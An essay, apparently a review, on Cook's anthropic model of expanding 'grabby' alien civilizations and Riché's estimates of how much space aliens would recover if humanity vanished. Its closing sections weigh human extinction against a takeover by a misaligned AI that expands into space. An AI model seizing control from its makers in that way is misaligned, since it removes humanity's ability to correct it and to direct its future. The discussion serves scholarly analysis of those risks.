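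Cook answered that some of the effect remains. If the universe became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and grabby civilizations fill it by 20 billion years, a long-lived planet still has 15 billion years to produce a civilization, three times as long as a planet like Earth has. If there are seven hard steps, the long-lived planet is about 2,200 times as likely to produce one.

Cook built a simplified model with seven hard steps of 1,000 billion years each. With a maximum planet lifetime (L_max) of 1,000 billion years, about 5,200 grabby civilizations exist by the deadline, and the likelihood of humanity's position under SSA is 10⁻²⁴. With an L_max of 10 billion years, there are only 0.4 grabby civilizations and no deadline, and the likelihood is 10⁻²⁰. SSA therefore seemed to favor the world of short-lived planets by a factor of 10,000.

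The second pair of figures appears to contain an error. Cook's formulas give about 31 civilizations and a likelihood of 2 × 10⁻²² when L_max is 10 billion years, and the published numbers fit an L_max of about 5 billion. With that correction, the advantage over a 10-billion-year world is only about 170-fold. Removing the deadline from the same formulas makes the world of long-lived planets roughly two trillion times less likely. So a deadline cancels nearly all of the larger effect, as Hanson argued, though Cook was right that some of it remains. In one example from the full model, with five hard steps, raising L_max from 5 billion to 10,000 billion years lowered the likelihood about 2,000-fold despite the deadline.

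Cook stood by the criticism about switching comparisons but conceded that the difficulty of particular evolutionary steps gives reason to expect the number of hard steps, *n*, to be more than three, regardless of how much time Earth has left. Cook called the original prior "naive" for ignoring this. The concession alone probably does not change the result much, because the 59% figure came from a prior that treats every value of *n* from 1 to 30 as equally likely.

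Cook showed that, under SSA, humanity's early date is not enough to infer grabby aliens. Short-lived planets also explain the date, and do so somewhat better where the evidence allows them. Hanson's deadline remains a good explanation if long-lived planets are known to be habitable, and Hanson was right that Cook's confidence in humanity being alone depends a lot on the priors. The failure to replicate therefore mostly reflects a disagreement about which universes were plausible before considering the evidence.

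### Whether an early date is evidence at all

Cook and Hanson both work out what follows if a theory is more credible when it makes humanity's arrival date typical. Some philosophers reject that inference and compare it to the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will probably end soon because otherwise we would be unusually early among all humans.

In 2007 Dennis Dieks objected that the doomsday argument relies on a peculiar state of knowledge, and his objection also applies to the argument for grabby aliens. That argument requires someone who knows which stars will have habitable planets, and for how long, but does not yet know that they live on Earth 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. Nobody has been in that position, and it is unclear how probable such a person should consider grabby aliens. A low enough starting probability would outweigh any gain from typicality.

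The critics also reverse the argument. If grabby civilizations fill the universe, most observers will live in one, far in the future. Finding ourselves early and outside any such civilization would then be evidence against grabby aliens. Cook's version of SSA with all observers in the reference class quantifies this reversed argument, and its estimates are only three or four percentage points higher than those for the smaller class. The reversal matters more to Hanson's conclusion than to Cook's, which already favored being alone.

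Both versions of Cook's evidence include the date of humanity's arrival, so the objection affects both. It applies to SSA but not to SIA, which counts civilizations like ours whether or not they are typical.

Another of the critics' points does threaten the SIA result. The grabby hypothesis assumes, among other things, that intergalactic expansion is possible and that civilizations can survive long enough to do it. Cook assumes a grabby fraction of at least 1%, which excludes universes where expansion is impossible. If they were included, nothing in those universes would limit the number of civilizations like humanity's, so SIA would enormously increase even a small prior probability of such universes. We could still be almost certain that other civilizations exist, but no longer that any of them are grabby.

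### If expanding aliens are quiet

Aliens might also expand without visibly changing the space they occupy, perhaps to hide from rivals, coexist with other expanding civilizations, or study young ones. Expansion may not require capturing most of a star's energy, which would be visible, although a common objection is that doing without that energy might slow expansion. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers 10-kilogram robotic probes that travel at 1% of the speed of light. They could cross the Milky Way's disk in about 10 million years, and launching one would take about as much energy as a square kilometer of solar collectors in space gathers in a few hours.

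Ivliev argues that if aliens expand this way, the absence of a visible frontier is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding within our past light cone. This undermines the stronger version of Cook's evidence, but the weaker version still holds if quiet aliens prevent new civilizations from arising in their territory. Under SIA, Cook estimates the chance that another intelligent civilization has arisen in our past light cone at about 50% given the stronger evidence and 80% given the weaker. Ivliev still doubts that old civilizations of this kind arose near enough to reach us, because even quiet probes should have left traces in the Solar System.

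Quiet aliens might instead let new civilizations arise and step in only when one threatens to become a rival. Earth could then lie inside their territory, and even the weaker evidence would fail. SIA would favor such worlds over those with ordinary grabby aliens, because they contain more civilizations like ours. But there would be no deadline to explain why humanity appeared so early, unless the aliens later stopped tolerating newcomers, perhaps after meeting rivals of their own. Cook's model omits this possibility. If it is true, aliens could already control the space that humanity's descendants might settle.

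## Earth's share of the universe and what extinction would cost

SIA makes grabby aliens almost certain, while SSA mostly makes them unlikely. No current observation settles which rule is right, and Cook prefers a method that avoids the choice. In the report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Cook asks how much weight each possible world should have in people's decisions, and calls this weight the world's decision-worthiness. The method builds on anthropic decision theory (ADT), in which one chooses a policy for all of one's copies instead of assigning anthropic probabilities.

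### Weighing worlds by what is at stake

For a total utilitarian, a world's decision-worthiness is

prior probability × fraction of civilizations that become grabby × number of civilizations like ours × Earth's actual volume

The last term is the space that a grabby civilization from Earth would hold after its neighbors have blocked its expansion. An average utilitarian cares about Earth's contribution relative to everyone else's, so Cook also divides by the total space that all grabby civilizations hold.

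Total and average utilitarians should act on opposite assumptions about whether humanity is alone in the observable universe. With the balanced prior, a total utilitarian should give only 0.2% of the weight to worlds where humanity is alone, and should expect about 40 grabby civilizations in a volume the size of the affectable universe. An average utilitarian should give 89% of the weight to worlds where humanity is alone. These weights guide decisions and are not probabilities, so a total utilitarian can think that humanity is probably alone and still act as if it is not.

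To see why, suppose two worlds are equally probable at the outset. One has 150 grabby civilizations per observable-universe-sized volume, and the other has one per thousand such volumes. If the same share of civilizations is in our position in both, the crowded world has 150,000 times as many copies of us. Even if neighbors take half of the territory that each copy's descendants could have had, the crowded world counts 75,000 times as much for a total utilitarian. For an average utilitarian, the space that all grabby civilizations hold rises roughly in step with the number of copies and nearly cancels its effect. The weights therefore stay close to the prior, which puts much of its probability on nearly empty universes.

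Cook counts only copies of us whose civilizations become grabby, and ignores copies in short-lived simulations. This choice assumes that present actions can shape what happens after expansion begins. Cook concedes that if the effects of those actions disappear before then, civilizations that expand matter no more than those that don't.

Cook finds total utilitarianism more appealing for finite worlds. But the universe may be infinite, and adding up welfare can then make every action look equally good. Some proposed fixes resemble average utilitarianism. Cook's method therefore avoids a dispute about probability but depends on a disputed question in ethics.

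### Two sample futures

Cook illustrates the results with two simulated worlds. The first, the best-fitting world under SIA, has about 7,000 grabby civilizations per volume the size of the observable universe. In this world, a civilization from Earth would get about 0.1% of the affectable universe, and 62% of grabby civilizations would be larger. Earth's civilization would still almost certainly hold the whole Laniakea Supercluster, which contains at least 100,000 galaxies, including the Milky Way.

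The second world has high decision-worthiness for a total utilitarian. In it, life must pass eight hard steps, 90% of intelligent civilizations become grabby, and there are about 150 grabby civilizations per observable-universe-sized volume. Earth's civilization would get 31% of the affectable universe and be larger than about 80% of the others. The median wait before a grabby civilization becomes visible from Earth is 20 billion years, compared with 1.5 billion in the first world.

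The 31% is consistent with Cook's other figures. Civilizations in this world expand at 0.85 times the speed of light, so without rivals Earth's civilization would reach 0.85³, or 61%, of the affectable universe. Cook says it gets about 49% of that maximum, which is 30% of the affectable universe. The difference from 31% is due to rounding.

The second world matters more to a total utilitarian because the number of grabby civilizations multiplied by Earth's share is about 46 there, compared with 7 in the first world. With equal priors and the same share of civilizations in our position, the second world counts nearly seven times as much. Under SIA, the first world would instead get about 1,700 times as much weight as the second, because the many civilizations there that never expand also count.

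However, Earth's 31% share is not typical. The second world has only about 7 grabby civilizations in a volume the size of the affectable universe, well below the 40 or so that a total utilitarian should expect. If 40 civilizations filled that volume, their average share would be 2.5%.

### Conflict and trade

The results so far assume that each civilization keeps whatever it reaches first. Cook also tries a simple model in which all grabby civilizations may fight over the affectable universe. The winner gets everything it could have reached without rivals, and the others get nothing. A civilization's chance of winning is the volume it actually holds divided by the total volume held by all grabby civilizations. Cook finds that a total utilitarian who thinks such a war is very likely should act as if there are no grabby aliens ahead.

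This result seems to depend on a flaw in the formula. In a nearly empty universe, grabby civilizations hold a tiny fraction of space, and dividing by that fraction gives a "chance" of winning far above 1. With one grabby civilization per thousand observable-universe-sized volumes, the "chance" is about 22,000. With the chance capped at 1, even certain war only halves the weight of a crowded world if civilizations expand at 0.8 times the speed of light, and cuts it to an eighth if they expand at half the speed of light. Neither reduction is nearly enough to overturn odds of 500 to one against being alone.

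Rivals might also destroy space rather than lose it. One speculative way is vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at up to the speed of light. In one of Cook's examples, about half the universe is eventually lost if one in 1,000 intelligent civilizations triggers it.

Trade makes crowded worlds more important. Suppose Earth's civilization can use some resources to create one unit of welfare at home, or trade them to aliens who will create *x* units in return. In Cook's model, the share of possible trades that return more than *x* units is e^(−*kx*). If *k* is 1, 37% of trades create more welfare than using the resources at home, and 14% create at least twice as much. If *k* is 0.1, the figures are 90% and 82%. With returns that high, even an average utilitarian should act as if grabby aliens exist, because they can influence so much more if the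 aliens do. Cook presents both models as toy examples.

### What Cook concludes

Cook says little about how much would be lost if humans went extinct. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling space loses at least 10¹⁴ potential human lives. Cook replies that if grabby aliens share our values, they may put the space to good use even if no grabby civilization ever comes from Earth. People who use SSA or average utilitarianism can't rely on this, since they should expect that only a civilization from Earth can reach most of the affectable universe. Human extinction also wouldn't prevent a grabby civilization from Earth if an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with its makers', expanded in humanity's place.

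Cook thinks the results matter most for the design of advanced AI. Humanity's descendants will probably not see another grabby civilization for hundreds of millions of years, and few present decisions will still matter by then. But humanity may hand control of the future to an AI whose values, decision theory or commitments become permanent. Altruists could try to design such systems to avoid conflict with alien civilizations, which would presumably also be run by AI systems.

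Cook gives no figure for the value of preventing either extinction or an AI takeover.

### How much aliens would recover

Maxime Riché supplied figures in a series of posts in 2025. The first, *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, separates two hypotheses. The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that most of the resources humanity's descendants could have used will go to space-faring civilizations whether or not humanity expands. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that other civilizations would create about as much value per unit of resources as humanity's would.

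The first hypothesis concerns the recovered share, the fraction of the space an Earth-originating civilization would have taken that aliens would fill if it never arose. Riché's estimates depend on how one weighs possible worlds:

| Weighting | Underlying model | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| ADT with total utilitarianism | Cook | 84% |
| SIA probabilities | Cook | 90% |
| Causal decision theory, ignoring copies | Cook | at most 50% |
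| ADT with total utilitarianism | Finnveden | 64% |

Riché read the first three figures off Cook's published graphs. The 84% comes from measuring areas in pixels, and a reading by eye gave 82%. The 50% is a rough upper bound. About half of Cook's prior probability is on worlds with fewer than three potential grabby civilizations in a volume the size of the affectable universe, and Riché assumes that aliens would recover very little in those worlds.

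Finnveden's figure comes from a separate simulation published in 2019. In it, a civilization from Earth gets about 5% of the affectable universe on average, and others would eventually have reached 64% of that territory. The 64% figure ranged from about 50% to 80% under different assumptions about travel speed, planet formation and the time life needs to develop. Cook's model gives a share slightly above the top of that range.

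Aliens would also tend to arrive later than humanity's descendants would have, after more stars have burned out. Riché guesses that this reduces the useful recovered share from 84% to about 79%.

### Whether the high figures need evidential decision theory

Riché says the high figures hold under evidential decision theory, in which people consider what their choices reveal about the choices of their copies. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, and nobody on Earth can affect a copy's distant galaxy. Riché therefore concludes that causal decision theorists can largely ignore the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis.

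But a causal decision theorist who accepts SIA seems to arrive at the same weights. SIA makes a world's probability proportional to its prior times the number of civilizations like ours. A total utilitarian then multiplies this by the stakes for our own civilization, which are its chance of becoming grabby times the volume it would get. The result is Cook's formula, so the recovered share is again 84%. The 90% in the table uses SIA's probabilities without weighting them by the stakes.

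This is an example of Armstrong's point that people who use SIA can make the same choices as people who use SSA. Their choices generally match when those using SIA follow causal decision theory and those using SSA follow evidential decision theory. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe an earlier proof that the policy someone would have chosen in advance is always compatible with causal decision theory if people's choices are linked only through exact copies, provided they use a rule like SIA. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to many, but not all, cases where others merely resemble the decision-maker. If others' behavior can change abruptly with the decision-maker's policy, sometimes no reasonable rule of this kind works.

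The high recovered share therefore requires either SIA or a decision theory that takes copies into account, but not both, because using both would count the copies twice. In the earlier example of two equally likely worlds, one with ten civilizations like ours and the other with one, SIA gave odds of ten to one in favor of the first. An evidential total utilitarian who then counts ten copies' gains against one copy's loss would bet as if the odds were 100 to one, although the best policy to choose in advance is to bet at ten to one.

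### Whether alien futures would be as good as ours

A civilization can fill space without using it well. Riché starts from the principle of mediocrity, which says that unless we know how human ancestry affects a civilization's far future, we should expect humanity's future to be about as valuable as any other civilization's.

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes several earlier writers who were less neutral. Brian Tomasik thought humans were plausibly more compassionate than a random alien civilization, but worried that minds modeled on ours might also suffer more in ways we care about. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz expected that what we would want after reflection overlaps more with our descendants' preferences than with aliens'. Anthony DiGiovanni warned that all the evidence comes from one species, which has extended its moral concern to outsiders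 but has also committed genocide and built factory farms.

In March 2025, Tremlett hosted a written debate on the EA Forum, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), where Riché put the two hypotheses to the guests. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, found the similarity hypothesis implausible. He argued that people today have some control over what humans do in the future but none over what aliens do, and that the best futures are far better than middling ones. Riché answered that the hypothesis compares the expected value of whole futures, not the effect of extra effort, and that we know too little to predict a difference.

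John's point still has some force. If people can steer the human future toward what they value, its expected value by their standards should already reflect that. Aliens will presumably steer their futures toward what they value, so how a human future compares with an alien one depends on how far the values of different civilizations converge.

William MacAskill, a moral philosopher at Oxford, was sympathetic to mediocrity but saw a problem with taking it literally. Suppose humanity's future is worth *V*, and a joint effort could raise or lower that value. We could then assign an average alien civilization *V* or the raised or lowered value, and MacAskill called it arbitrary to pick *V*. He suggested asking how humanity's prospects compare with those of a civilization drawn at random.

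Riché replied that this is probably not a big issue if the possible values differ by less than 1%, though they might differ more for people choosing the values of the first superintelligent AI. That reply fits poorly with Riché's proposal to put less effort into preventing extinction and more into improving the civilization humanity creates. If a joint effort couldn't change the future's value by even 1%, there would be little to gain from trying to improve it.

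### The cost of extinction and of AI takeover

Let *r* be the recovered share and *q* the value of what aliens do with a region of space, relative to what humanity's descendants would have done with it. If humanity goes extinct, a fraction 1 − *rq* of the value that Earth's civilization would have created is lost. The table is illustrative because nobody has a good estimate of *q*.

| Recovered share *r* | *q* = 1 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0 | *q* = −1 |
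|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 1 | 1.84 |
| 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 1 | 1.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.50 |

If aliens would recover Riché's 84% of the space and use it as well as we would, preventing extinction would preserve about a sixth as much long-run value as it would in an otherwise empty universe. This is consistent with MacAskill's comment to Riché that the discount is at most a factor of ten. But if aliens would use the space only half as well, extinction would still lose 58% of the value, and if their use of it would be worthless, extinction would lose all of the value regardless of how much space they recovered. None of this reduces the harm to the people extinction would kill.

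A successor species on Earth might also recover some of the loss. In 2023 MacAskill suggested that one could reasonably put the chance of another technological species evolving here at 90%. In Tremlett's symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen thought this very unlikely, because evolution may not tend to repeat the cumulative technological culture that sets humans apart. If a successor did appear, its late start would only slightly reduce the volume it could reach.

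An AI takeover differs from extinction because the AI could expand and keep aliens out of the space. If its use of the space is worth a fraction *x* of ours, the takeover loses 1 − *x*, whatever the recovered share. A takeover is therefore worse than extinction whenever *x* is less than *rq*. In an empty universe, a takeover is worse only if the AI does more harm than good. But with a recovered share of 84% and aliens as good as us, a takeover by an AI that creates nothing of value loses everything, whereas extinction loses 16%.

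The value of *x* is as uncertain as that of *q*. John asked Riché whether letting a misaligned AI loose would be much like letting another civilization take over. Riché thought it would not, because humanity and alien civilizations each have some chance of giving their AI good values, while with a misaligned AI, that has already failed. MacAskill was more open to the idea that civilizations built by AI could be comparable to others, and put the chance that many AIs would be conscious after a takeover at 80% or more. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, expected an AI that takes over to be neither conscious nor interested in anything humans value.

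Riché uses this comparison to suggest that developers could give early AI systems a preference against colonizing space, and remove it once they can reliably correct the systems. If a misaligned AI then took over Earth but stayed there, aliens could still reach the rest of the space. This would help only if *x* is below *rq*, meaning that aliens would make better use of the space than the AI would, even after allowing for the part they never reach.
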